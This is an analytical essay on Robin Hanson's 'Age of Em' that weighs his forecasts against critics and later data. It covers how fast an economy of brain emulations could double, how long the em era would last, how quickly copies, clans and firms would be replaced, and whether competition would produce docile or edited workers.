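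Moving physical objects involves far longer delays. A one-hour flight lasts about 42 days for a kilo-em, and a seven-month trip to Mars would last nearly 600 years. Ems could travel by sending their data instead, if they trusted the security at both ends, but goods must be moved physically. Goods that spend a month at sea would arrive in an economy twice the size, where better products might already be on sale. Because of these delays, Hanson expects production to be local and the whole era to take place on Earth. Fast ems would also find ordinary computers slower and less useful.

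### How fast output could double

Hanson's estimate of a doubling time of weeks rests partly on how quickly factories could copy themselves. He writes, in a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, that today's machine shops and factories take about one to three months to make machines similar in quantity, quality, variety and value to their own. Two or three decades before he wrote, engineers had also sketched nearly self-copying systems that would take 6 to 12 months. If factories can also make the workers, growth is no longer limited by the time it takes people to grow up. Hanson thinks innovation could shorten these copying times further.

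The rest of the support comes from economic history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged and every 900 years once they farmed, while industrial output doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. The article says that a similar jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. The book's opening chapters, *Introduction*, describe doubling "every few weeks or months", which fits these numbers better.

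Hanson admits that nobody understands this pattern well. He suggests that each jump came from a faster way of spreading innovations, such as trade networks among farmers or scientific societies in early industry. But he expects em growth to come less from innovation than from making more ems. If so, the next jump would have a different cause from the earlier ones, and it's not clear why it should be about the same size. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects more broadly that past cases can help correct a known bias, such as people's habit of underestimating how long their projects will take, but have no general power to constrain expectations about the future.

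Caplan rejected the whole range, writing on Econlib that the world economy will never double in a year, much less in a month, because of "political, economic, technological, and social bottlenecks". He added that a claim of monthly doubling needs extraordinary evidence, which he said Hanson doesn't have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked in the comments what bottleneck in the infrastructure no amount of technological progress could double in a year, but Caplan's post doesn't name one.

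Ten years later there is better evidence on the physical part of this dispute. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. The calculation replaces all human labour with robots and computers but otherwise keeps the production methods of 2017. If the economy reinvests everything, its output must satisfy

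x = A · x + D · x + g · K · x

where x lists the output of every industry, A · x is the materials they use up, D · x replaces worn-out equipment, and K · x is the equipment they need to have. Growing at a rate g therefore takes g · K · x of new equipment. Only one value of g solves the equation with positive output in every industry, and it is the fastest rate at which the whole economy can keep growing.

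The post estimates that the economy would double every 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, or every nine months if they never stopped. These estimates allow for poorer ores, a costlier renewable power grid and construction delays. If people consume a plausible share of the output, the doubling times lengthen to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. The price of robots matters little. A $30,000 robot working around the clock would earn back its price in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy could double in a little over two years with factories running at today's hours. The post notes that Davidson and Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, found similar rates in their 2025 work on the industrial explosion. Hanson's 2001 model, in which the economy doubles every 18 months, is also close.

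*The AI industrial explosion part 4* suggests why this is so much slower than Hanson's factory estimate. It calculates how long each industry's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself. Machine shops take about 19 days and makers of machine tools about 29, which is near the bottom of Hanson's range. But with the same methods the whole economy could double only about every seven months, because it also needs power stations, oil wells and steel mills. Hanson seems to have measured one of the quickest parts of industry and applied the result to all of it.

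Better technology could close some of the gap. The same post describes a solar power system designed for fast copying, with thin panels meant to last one year instead of 25. It finds that such a system could double every ten days to a month, even with transport delays and the cost of the factories that make it. Nobody has built panels of this kind at scale. Robots and computer chips need longer supply chains than solar power does, so they may be the limit. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses a case for weekly doublings, with a last phase in which factories build things atom by atom. The solar calculation excludes that technology as speculative.

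These rates also describe an economy already rebuilt around heavy industry. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the same tables and estimates that total output would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity supply would double in about four years, and again in another two. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. The supply of precision gears currently limits humanoid robot output to about 500,000 a year, 30 times the present level, but Epoch AI expects that limit to rise.

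Binder also answers the objection about bottlenecks. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it up, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This assumes the freed workers can learn the task. Binder argues that the time firms take to adopt new technology would delay rapid growth but not prevent it.

Caplan therefore looks too confident about annual doubling, at least if machines can do all the work. But monthly doubling would require production methods that exist only as designs, so his demand for more evidence still seems fair.

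### The same growth on two clocks

Suppose that Hanson is right and output doubles every month. For a kilo-em a month lasts about 83 years, so the growth rate it experiences is

2^(1/83) − 1 ≈ 0.8% a year

The world economy today doubles about every 15 years, or 4.7% growth a year, so the kilo-em's world grows less than a fifth as fast as ours. Hanson made the same comparison in a TED talk, transcribed by Digitalcast.

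| Who is watching | Subjective length of a month | Growth per subjective year | Subjective length of two calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired em at 1/1,000 of human speed | 44 minutes | 12,000 doublings | 17.5 hours |
| Human | 1 month | 12 doublings | 2 years |
| Em at 100 times human speed | 8.3 years | 8.7% | 200 years |
| Kilo-em | 83 years | 0.8% | 2,000 years |

The humans who own part of this economy see it double 24 times in two years, far faster than any economy in history has grown. A kilo-em that works for a subjective century sees output little more than double. Most of the growth consists of additional ems, so even that doubling might hardly change how any one of them lives.

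This calm is partly built into the scenario. If ems choose a speed that fits a career into one doubling of the economy, they will see about one doubling per career whether the economy doubles in a week or a year. But if their speed is fixed at 1,000 times human speed, the doubling time matters a lot. A weekly doubling would mean growth of 3.7% per subjective year, not far from what we are used to. A yearly doubling, which is closer to the estimate from the input-output tables, would take 1,000 subjective years, about as long as a doubling took in the farming era.

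The size of the economy after two years is even more sensitive. In the TED talk, Hanson said that the em world would grow roughly a hundred times faster than ours, which implies a doubling about every eight weeks. The economy would then double 13 times instead of 24 in two years, and output would grow about 10,000-fold instead of 17 million-fold. Hanson considers both doubling times plausible, so forecasts of the em economy's size are very unreliable.

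The two ways of counting time also affect who saves. If investments grow as fast as the economy, a human's money doubles every month, while a kilo-em with the same investment earns 0.8% per subjective year. Hanson argued in 1994 that fast minds would find investing less attractive because interest rates would seem low to them, and that slower minds would be more tempted to save. Many owners of capital might therefore be slower minds, who experience little subjective time while their investments grow.

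### When the era would end

Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, mainly because he measures eras in doublings. By the book's count, the economy doubled seven to ten times in each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. Ten more doublings, at one or two months each, would take 10 to 20 months. After that, growth might speed up again, perhaps to a doubling every few hours. But the rule is loose. Hanson wrote in the IEEE Spectrum article that the industrial economy had already doubled ten times, which made the next era seem overdue.

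*Researcher Returns Diminish* gives a more specific reason for the era to end, which is that somebody would eventually design AI that outdoes ems. Hanson judged from past progress that ordinary AI research would need two to four centuries to reach human level. At today's growth rate, the economy would double 20 times in three centuries. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings of progress would remain, which an economy that doubled monthly would complete in ten months. If half of that economy's growth came from making more ems, with no new ideas, the remaining progress would take 20 doublings, or 20 months.

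Some readers thought that AI would arrive within hours of the first ems. They imagined that a million excellent researchers, each running at a million times human speed, would finish three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that such a team would cost as much as a trillion ems at human speed, so the em economy would first have to grow enormously. He also argued that progress grows only as roughly the square root of the number of researchers. That argument alone would delay AI by only hours, since the square root of a hundred-billion-fold speedup is still about 300,000, enough to finish the work in a little over eight hours. Hanson's stronger replies seem to be the cost of the team and his point that most innovation happens outside formal research.

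The estimate of two to four centuries now looks wrong, as a commenter on the post points out. Binder reports that AI systems now produce original proofs of open problems, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. If human-level AI comes before ems, the length of the era can't be calculated this way, because there are no doublings left to wait for.

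Energy limits could also end it, or at least end growth of this kind. People now use about 18 terawatts of power, and the solar design in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* would produce about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the land on Earth. That increase is a little over eight doublings, or about eight months at Hanson's pace. After 24 doublings, an economy that used as much energy per unit of output as ours would need more than a thousand times the sunlight that reaches the planet. Hanson expects em hardware to use much less energy than a brain at the same speed, but most of the later doublings would still have to come from getting more out of each unit of energy. That fits poorly with his view that innovation would matter less to ems than to us.

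The short era is partly a forecast and partly a limit on how far Hanson is willing to guess, since he says he does not know what would follow it. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, on Overcoming Bias, he notes that important new ways to calculate and communicate, such as writing and mathematics in the farming era, appeared around the middle of each past era. Ems might similarly develop a language for sharing brain states, or better markets for pooling their beliefs. He calls this crude speculation. He told Klein only that something else may happen after a year or two, "I know not what".

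So any claim that competition in this economy would be endless should specify how time is measured. Two calendar years would be a brief part of a human life, but a kilo-em would experience them as 2,000 years, longer than almost any human institution has lasted. The economy would double 24 times in that period, more than twice as many times as it has in the industrial era so far. Shortages of land and energy depend on the number of doublings, regardless of how fast anyone thinks. How long firms, habits and loyalties last probably depends more on subjective time.

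### Slow people in a fast world

Humans and retired ems would have the most to lose if the em civilisation were unstable, because so much of its history would pass during their lives. A person who hopes to live another 30 years needs it to remain stable for 30,000 kilo-em years. An em retired at a thousandth of human speed would experience the whole two-year era in less than a day, and the data centre would have to survive for a thousand calendar years for it to live one subjective year. Slate Star Codex suggests that the retiree with $10 of savings would probably die in a war within a couple of its own minutes.

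A commenter on *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101* applies this to savings, with the example of ems that live 500 years in a month. For them, an investment that a human holds for one calendar year lasts about as long as recorded history. The commenter asks how likely anyone would be to get back money invested that long ago.

In a related argument about violence, Caplan said that a small risk of conflict in each em generation becomes a very large one over a human generation. For example, suppose the chance of a disastrous conflict is 1% in every 25 subjective years. Kilo-ems live through 80 such periods in two calendar years, which brings the chance to about 55%. Over 25 calendar years, such a conflict is practically certain. Caplan thought the risk per generation would also rise as ems drifted apart from humans.

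Hanson answers that the institutions that keep peace among the strong may also protect the weak, and later sections examine how far to trust that. The arithmetic also assumes that the danger grows with subjective time, as it might if the causes were grudges and political quarrels. If wars come mostly from shifts in wealth and power, the number of doublings would matter more. Some threats, such as earthquakes, depend on calendar time. We can't easily tell from the historical record which measure of time matters most for war, because everyone in it has lived at the same speed.

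## How copies, clans and firms would be replaced

An economy can replace its workers quickly while its firms and leading families hardly change, or the reverse. In Hanson's scenario, most copies last for hours, careers last a century or more of subjective time, and the leading clans may last the whole era. We can infer little about clans or firms from evidence about copies, so the claim of rapid turnover needs separate support for each.

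### Copies that last for hours

According to *Introduction*, the book's opening chapters, most ems at any moment are spurs working on tasks that take several hours. For a kilo-em, an eight-hour working day takes about 29 seconds of calendar time, so much of the workforce would be replaced about twice a minute.

Hanson expects ems to accept the ending of a spur because it loses only a few hours of memories. An em about to end would see the choice as whether to remember the day, rather than whether to die. In 1994, Hanson compared the loss to forgetting a party after drinking too much. He also thought that selection would favour this attitude. Suppose a new copy has a small chance of making a fortune, but will probably run out of money and lose its hardware. Ems who see that outcome as lost memories rather than death will take a risk that others refuse, and if such ventures pay on average,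 they will end up with more copies.

The reviewer in Reason doubted that spurs would accept their end without resisting, since each would be a complete emulation of a person. But the reviewer also noted that a spur would have only the energy and computing time its task needed, so it would have little scope to rebel.

Hanson also expects firms to copy and retire teams as units. If an em becomes depressed or lovesick, its employer may go back to a version saved before the trouble began. A firm that replaces a tired team with a copy saved that morning gets the same skills, habits and friendships. So copies could turn over extremely fast without the employer noticing much difference.

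### Why minds would wear out

Ems that are not spurs would keep working until younger ems outcompeted them. Their bodies don't age, but Hanson expects their minds to lose flexibility. In his blog post *Why Does Software Rot?*, he argues that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this in brains, software, product design, species and single cells. Older people, for example, tend to be worse at unfamiliar problems but keep much of what they have learned.

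Hanson's estimates of how long a mind stays useful vary. In the 1994 essay, he suggests that minds might reach their limits after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. In the book, productivity peaks somewhere between age 50 and a few centuries, depending on the job, and ems have to retire within a few centuries. He gives shorter figures in interviews. In the Future Thinkers podcast episode *Robin Hanson*, he says a mind becomes fragile after "a century or two", and in an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he says a useful career lasts perhaps one century. A kilo-em does a century of work in about five weeks, so 20 such careers would fit one after another into a two-year era. If careers lasted three centuries, fewer than seven would fit.

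The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) called the underlying idea "Hanson's law of computing" and thought that software contradicts it. Linux began as a way to run Unix on an early PC, and after decades of changes it runs much of the internet and underlies Android. The name of Apache, a widely used web server, is a pun on "a patched server". Lemire argued that such programs became more flexible as people changed them. He also argued that programmers often start from scratch because writing code is more fun than reading it.

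Hanson replied that these programs have lasted because their core design, which he calls the architecture, has stayed the same. His term for the parts that people can change without disturbing the rest is "content". As content accumulates on an architecture, the architecture gets harder to change, and when a new environment requires a different one, people usually have to start again. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he still argues that large programs inevitably rot.

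The reply makes Hanson's claim more plausible, but it also suggests that careers would end when jobs change, regardless of the worker's age. An em contract lawyer might stay competitive for a thousand subjective years if contract law hardly changed. Since Hanson expects jobs to change about as fast as the economy doubles, a kilo-em's job would change every 83 subjective years, close to the shorter figures for a career. If the economy doubled once a year, careers could last much longer by the same reasoning.

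The evidence from human ageing is also hard to apply to emulations. Brain cells deteriorate with age, but an emulation need not copy that deterioration. Nobody knows how a healthy mind would cope with 300 years of experience, since no human has lived even half that long.

Hanson describes one important exception in *More Than Death, Fear Decay*. Individual animals age, but generalist species, which can live in many environments, have stayed adaptable for very long periods. He concludes that a lasting system must have some level that doesn't decay, and that maintaining this level has probably required large evolutionary sacrifices.

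For ems, a saved copy of a young mind could serve the same purpose cheaply. A copy doesn't lose flexibility in storage, so a clan could use it to start a new career whenever older members wore out. The 1994 essay already mentions this option. After two calendar years in storage, the copy would have missed about 2,000 years of kilo-em history and would need new training. But a kilo-em can complete 30 subjective years of training in only 11 days, and many copies could share the cost.

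In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, however, Hanson guesses that ems would give way to copies of fresh scans of young humans. A scan of somebody new would found another clan rather than renew an existing one, as a saved copy does.

### Why so few clans would do most of the work

Hanson's figures for the number of clans vary too, with about 1,000 in the book and a few hundred in interviews. In 1994 he thought billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job. These all seem to be rough guesses, but they all imply that copies of a tiny fraction of humanity would supply most of the labour.

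Copying would let the best person at a job do nearly all of it. Today the second-best surgeon has plenty of patients because the best surgeon can treat only so many. If hospitals could run any number of copies of either surgeon at the same cost, even a small difference in skill could decide who got most of the work.

Hanson estimates the size of such differences in *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the paperback edition of his book. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 10 billion people is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average.) The gap between the best and the second-best is only about 0.147 standard deviations. Using the spread of wages today, Hanson calculates that the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3%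 more productive than the second-best and 5% more than the third-best. These numbers fit together if each standard deviation makes a worker about 25% more productive:

1.25^6.4 ≈ 4.2 and 1.25^0.147 ≈ 1.033

So em workers could be extremely good at their jobs and still have close rivals. Hanson calculates that a lead of this size would let members of the best clan take about 20 more minutes of leisure a day than their rivals. He thinks the true figure is higher, partly because real abilities probably include more extreme outliers than a bell curve predicts. He notes that each of the world's five richest people has recently been about 10% richer than the next. With similar gaps between clans, members of the best clan could take about an extra hour a day.

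Small gaps make each clan's position less secure, however. If the leader is 3% ahead, a rival that gets 4% better will overtake it.

The cost of training also favours big clans, because more copies share it. Hanson adds that clans whose members undercut one another on wages would die out, since they couldn't recover what they spend on training and marketing. He also suggests, in *The Future of Inequality*, that people may prefer to deal with the few hundred types of person they know well, so a newcomer who was slightly better at the job might lose to somebody familiar.

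The same post compares occupations to product categories. Hanson cites a study of food and sporting goods brands in which a few big brands held most of the market in most categories, though none held more than 75%. He expects a few clans to dominate each occupation in the same way. But he thinks probably no single clan would contain more than a third of all ems, which would still leave room for strong competition.

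The first people to become ems would also have a head start in experience, costs and reputation. In 1994 Hanson thought this lead would be especially large if the first model of a brain cost far more to make than to copy, or if hardware were already cheap enough to run the first uploads very fast. He argued against delaying the technology because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, giving the first uploads an even bigger lead. In his chapter summaries for the book, Hanson adds that the transition would be broad if computers were the last of the three technologies to be ready, and narrow if scanning or cell models came last.

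In the book's account of history, latecomers have done better with each great transition. All but one subspecies of early humans died out. Later, many foragers became farmers, and the gains from industry spread from England to much of the world. Hanson attributes this to latecomers getting better at copying whoever went first. He expects ems to break the pattern, because most people couldn't become successful workers just by copying what the first ems did.

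The first clans might also be at a disadvantage because their founders would be older. Hanson expects the first scans, which would destroy the brain, to be of people at the peak of their careers, who could start earning at once. Later scans would be of young people, who learn better. If minds wear out with experience, a clan founded by a 50-year-old would already have lost decades of flexibility and would have no younger copy to go back to. Hanson told Horgan that he was already too old to have a chance of founding a successful clan.

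### How quickly a better clan could take over

An illustration helps to show how fast selection could change which clans are on top. The numbers are invented and are not estimates by Hanson. Suppose a clan supplies 1% of all workers, and each time the economy doubles, its numbers grow 5% more than its rivals' do. If its rivals go from 100 workers to 200, an equally large group from this clan goes from 100 to 210. The ratio of the clan's members to everyone else starts at 1/99 and rises by a factor of 1.05 with each doubling. The clan reaches half the market after n doublings, when

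(1/99) · 1.05^n = 1, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94

| Extra growth per doubling | Doublings needed to go from 1% to half | Share after 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 155 | 2% |
| 5% | 94 | 3% |
| 10% | 48 | 9% |
| 20% | 25 | 45% |

A two-year era with monthly doublings has only 24 doublings. To grow from a 1% share to half in that time, a clan would need an advantage of about 21% per doubling. Even a 1% starting share is a generous assumption. If 1,000 clans started with equal shares, each would have 0.1%, and a clan with a 5% advantage per doubling would need about 142 doublings to reach half.

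The calculation assumes that a clan gains share only by growing slightly faster than its rivals, but one clan can also replace another on existing hardware. An employer who finds a better worker could end the old team's contracts and load copies of that worker without waiting for more computers. If every employer in a trade did this, a clan with a 3% lead might take over the trade within days. A clan could also buy a firm and replace the staff with its own members.

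Other clans might copy the better clan's methods. This would spread a good method quickly, but it would also remove the advantage that was changing the clans' shares. Small tweaks to minds would work the same way if they helped anyone who used them. So even if the em world would eliminate unproductive practices faster than ours does, as Hanson predicts, it may not eliminate clans faster.

### How long firms would last

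Hanson expects em firms to be larger and better managed than today's firms, with bigger market shares but lower markups. Big market shares often go with high markups today, so this combination requires the few remaining firms to compete hard. Hanson also expects more hostile takeovers and more privately held firms. Clans would buy stakes in the firms that employ their members, which would give both sides a reason to trust each other.

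*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence on how long firms last. It covers more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, and counts a company as born when it first reported sales in a large financial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them. By this measure, half of any group of companies disappears in about ten years. Counting only companies that were both born and died during the study gives a half-life of seven years, but leaves out the longest-lived companies. Methods that include the survivors give 10 to 12 years.

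More recent data from the same database are consistent with this. According to *The Effects of the Pandemic on Market Power and Profitability* (2023), an average of 5.7% of companies left each year from 1965 to 2019, which implies a half-life of just under 12 years. The rate rose to 7% in 2020 and 17.6% in 2021. If the 2021 rate had continued, the half-life would have been less than four years.

Daepp and colleagues also found that a company's risk of disappearing hardly depends on its age. This counts against Hanson's view that firms decay as minds do, since decay should make old firms disappear more often. He accepts that some systems die at a constant rate, but he lists firms among those that age. However, only 8% of the disappearances were bankruptcies or liquidations, which weakens this evidence. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45%, and an acquired company may continue under another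 name with most of the same staff.

How long em firms would last depends on what sets a firm's lifespan. If it's the time its members experience, a ten-year half-life becomes 3.65 calendar days for a firm of kilo-ems. If it's how much the economy grows, the half-life becomes about 20 days when output doubles every month, because today's economy completes two thirds of a doubling in ten years.

| What a firm's lifespan depends on | Half-life in an em economy | Share left after two calendar years |
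|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 10 years | 87% |
| Doublings of the economy | about 20 days | about 1 in 70 billion |
| Subjective time of kilo-ems | under 4 days | practically none |

The tiny shares in the last column may be too low, because more firms survive to old age than a constant half-life predicts. Daepp and colleagues calculate that at a death rate of about 10% a year, only one company in a billion would last 200 years, yet Japan and Europe have several that are older. Typical firms would still have very short lives, unless their lifespans depend on calendar time. That might be true of a firm that runs power stations or mines, which take months to build however fast its managers think.

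There is weak evidence against the idea that lifespans follow economic growth. Van Esbroeck (2025), in *Schumpeterian Dynamism or Socialization*, studied the largest firms on the Brussels Stock Exchange and found that their chance of staying at the top remained fairly stable for almost two centuries. Belgium's growth rate varied a lot during that time, so turnover at the top doesn't seem to have followed growth closely.

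The largest firms also last longer than typical ones. *Why Do Big Firms Stay on Top?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes research on the 20 largest firms in each of many countries. Of the firms at the top in 2000, 43.8% were still there in 2018. At a steady rate, half of those remaining would drop out about every 15 years. *Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21% of the largest American industrial companies of 1955 were still among the largest companies in 2018, which implies a half-life of about 28 years. Another 21% survived inside companies that had bought them, and counting these raises the half-life to about 50 years. A firm can drop off these lists without dying, so the largest firms must last much longer than the average listed company.

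In an em economy, a 28-year half-life for the largest firms would shrink to about ten days if turnover kept pace with ems' subjective time, or eight weeks if it kept pace with the economy's doublings. Either way, few of the largest firms at the start of a two-year era would still be among the largest at the end.

### Whether the same clans would stay on top

None of this shows that clans would be replaced quickly. A firm can disappear in a merger while the same clans keep doing its work, and a clan can replace all its members in a day without losing market share.

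Ma and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on this question because they distinguish the survival of individual firms from the survival of a generation of firms. Companies founded between about 1880 and 1920 have dominated American manufacturing ever since. The median age of the largest industrial companies was about 30 in 1917, 60 in 1955 and 100 in 2018. But the leading companies within that generation changed a lot. Of the 388 industrial companies on the 2018 list, 137 came from that generation, and only 50 of these had been among the largest 388 in 1955.

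Ma and colleagues explain this with a model of how firms enter, grow and fail. Around the end of the nineteenth century, a technology that rewarded large-scale production became cheap to adopt. New firms could choose it, while older ones were too rigid to switch. The new firms then got better with practice, which kept most later entrants from catching up. The researchers also tested faster market growth and rising startup costs as explanations, but neither fitted the data well.

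The first successful ems might form a generation like this. They would be the first to use a technology that rewards scale, and they could keep what they learned in saved copies. Individual clans might rise and fall, as manufacturers did, even if nearly all the leaders still came from the first wave of scans. However, a century is about seven doublings of today's economy, so nobody has seen such a generation last through 24 doublings.

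American retail had no such generation. The average age of its largest companies was 60 to 70 years each time Ma and colleagues measured it, because newer firms kept replacing older ones. The researchers found no sign that retailers gained a lasting advantage from experience, and suggest that imitation may be easier in retail. If clans could easily imitate each other's training and methods, they might replace one another as retailers do. This seems less likely if much of a clan's advantage comes from a mind that rivals cannot legally copy.

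Wealth would also help the early clans. They could own the hardware that newcomers have to rent, pay for more training, and buy stakes in promising rivals. Hanson expects wealth to be more unequal among ems because some could live and save indefinitely. By his figure, fortunes ten times larger are about 25 times rarer among the rich today, and he expects them to be only ten times rarer among ems. Old ems who could no longer compete for work could still own much of the economy and use their money to support younger members of their clans.

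Politics may protect leaders who are no longer the best. In the research described by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, innovation helped firms stay on top, but size helped more. In Italy, large firms that lost their political connections after the fascist regime collapsed in 1943 and 1944 became much more likely to lose their dominance. Hanson assumes strong competition and little regulation, which would weaken such protection, but rich clans would have good reason to seek it.

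There may also be few new challengers. Almost everyone who could found a clan during a two-year era would already have been born when it began. Once firms had scanned the most promising young people, they would have to look for talent they had missed. Newcomers would probably have their best chance early, while scanning was still expensive and firms had tried only a few candidates. Later changes in the work could still displace leading clans, since the people best suited to the first em jobs might not be the best suited after ten or twenty doublings.

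Turnover among leading firms doesn't prevent business from becoming more concentrated. According to NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses*, a research summary covering ten advanced economies, the largest firms' share of sales, profits and capital grew between 1900 and 2020. Clans could likewise replace one another at the top while a few at a time still did most of the work. But even Hanson's own scenario gives little reason to expect rapid turnover of clans. Employers would have to switch readily to clans they didn't know for gains of a few percent, and the early clans would have to have little success in using their money and reputation to prevent it.

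## Whether competition would leave the workers human

Hanson assumes that whichever clans stayed on top, their members would still think and feel like people. In most of his social forecasts, he takes something known about humans, such as how workers bond in teams, and applies it to ems. These forecasts fail if competition soon produces workers without ordinary human psychology. Bryan Caplan, Scott Alexander and the philosopher Nick Bostrom each describe a way this could happen. Caplan's argument depends on whom employers choose to copy, Alexander's on small edits to the copies, and Bostrom's on splitting minds into parts.

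### An attitude that selection would change

Hanson himself expects competition to change a deep human attitude towards death, since selection would favour ems who see the end of a spur as a loss of memories rather than as death. Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed the book on his blog, Slate Star Codex, adds that ems who dislike the idea could not stop this change, because others would volunteer for the short jobs and the objectors would fall behind economically.

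Hanson's figures support this. Because spurs at least halve costs, a clan that refused to end its spurs would need to be at least twice as productive as its rivals to keep its short jobs, and he expects most productivity leads to be far smaller. This doesn't require editing anyone's mind, because even if only one person in a hundred had the right attitude, employers could still choose from 100 million people.

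There is no evidence on how a spur would feel in its last minutes. An em might accept the idea in the morning and feel differently by evening. But clans could see from their records which members finished calmly and copy those. Ems would also not lose all fear of destruction, since Hanson expects them to fear war.

So Hanson's scenario already depends on selection changing how workers feel about their own ending. His critics dispute where such changes would stop.

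### Docile workers

Hanson expects employers to copy only a tiny sample of humanity. Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He argued that if they did, most of the details in Hanson's book would be roughly the opposite of what would happen.

In a later post, Caplan (2016) argues that most humans would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would at first control which brains they copied and what conditions the copies woke up in, so slavery would be an option. Apart from morals and law, he says, a selfish owner's only reason to avoid slavery is that owners usually can't tell how much a worker can do. Em owners could find out by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, then hold the rest to the same standard. They would also breed ems for docility, as farmers do with animals, so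 they would have little reason to fear a revolt later. Caplan concludes that a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves "with little human personality".

Hanson replied that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would have to be volunteers or murder victims. *Imagine A Mars Boom* compares them to a thousand top workers taking a one-way trip to Mars, who would not go if they expected to become slaves. This seems right about the first ems, but it applies less to later ems, because Hanson expects firms to scan promising young children soon afterwards, and a child can hardly volunteer in the same sense. He also concedes, in *The Future of Slavery*, that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole slave sector.

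Much therefore depends on whether docile slaves would get more done. Hanson reads the research on slavery as showing that owners used close control and pain mainly for simple work, such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. Slaves in complex jobs usually had more discretion and some income of their own, because their motivation mattered more. Hanson found no data on how much buyers valued docility. Personality research links docility most strongly to neuroticism, which makes workers less productive, but also to agreeableness, which makes them more productive. Hanson adds that slave owners would have little profit to gain because ems' wages would be low.

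Caplan answered that most research on motivation covers workers who can quit, and that terror motivates those who can't. His example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. But one case can't show that free scientists would have done worse, and the American project, which didn't rely on such threats, finished first.

The speed at which ems run also makes close control harder. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that an owner who checked on ordinary ems once a day would see them only once every three or four years of the ems' time. He compared this to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Owners could appoint em overseers, but the overseers would need judgement and initiative, which very docile workers seem likely to lack.

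A rough calculation with Hanson's figures shows how much docility would have to be worth for employers to select for it. Suppose docility is unrelated to productivity, and each standard deviation of ability makes a worker 25% more productive. If employers considered only the most docile tenth of 10 billion people, the best candidate would be a little less productive than the best person overall.

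| Whom employers would consider | Number of candidates | Lead of the best person overall over the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Most docile 10% | 1 billion | 8% |
| Most docile 1% | 100 million | 18% |
| Most docile one in a million | 10,000 | 78% |

Employers could therefore get fairly docile workers at low cost. Choosing from the most docile 1% would be worthwhile if docility cut costs by about 15%. Choosing only the most robot-like person in a million would have to cut costs by nearly half to be worthwhile. If docile people are also less productive, as Hanson suspects, choosing them would cost employers more. However, a commenter on *Imagine A Mars Boom* noted that docile people tend to earn less for the same work, so a search that used wages to identify able people would tend to miss them.

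Hanson and Caplan also tried to measure how much of the book depends on this. Caplan first estimated that at least 90% of its details were wrong, then checked five pages and lowered his estimate to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reviewed Caplan's 23 quotations, set aside four, and counted Caplan as disagreeing with 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Half of those 12 disagreements came from Caplan's claim that ems would be robot-like. For example, the book says that ems can take comfort in knowing their clan planned for most disturbing life events. Caplan replied in *Hanson's Predictions* that ems would mainly be upset by doing a bad job for their human creators. Five pages are a small sample, but they suggest that the book's details about social life are more vulnerable to the objection than its economics.

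If ems were only moderately docile, much of Hanson's method would still work. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by comparing them with ourselves. Full slavery would change more. Caplan thinks ems would own nothing, so no clan would have wealth to protect its position. Human owners would compete through the clans they owned, and Caplan expects the ems themselves to pose no serious threat to humanity, even in the long run.

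### Small edits and the ascended economy

Alexander's objection requires only small changes to the copies themselves. Hanson's own scenario includes about 1,000 useful tweaks. Stimulants can already focus attention, and some antidepressants can reduce sexual desire. An edit to an em could have a similar effect on a single region of the brain, with no body to suffer side effects. Researchers could test the edit on thousands of copies and reload any that it harmed. Alexander expects employers to keep their workers on the equivalent of a much better stimulant all the time.

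Alexander also worries about "wireheading", or stimulating the brain's reward centre directly. This takes surgery in humans but might take only a line of code in an em. He thinks that if employers controlled the stimulation, they could create workers who never had or wanted a thought about anything except their task. He considers this condition more abject than slavery.

This leads him to an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Land. Alexander imagines a car battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software because each replacement is profitable. Automated funds then replace its shareholders, and other automated firms replace its customers. If this happened everywhere, firms would trade with each other and the economy would keep growing, but no one would benefit. Alexander calls this an *ascended economy*, and sees almost no interesting difference between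 it and an em economy that made full use of edits.

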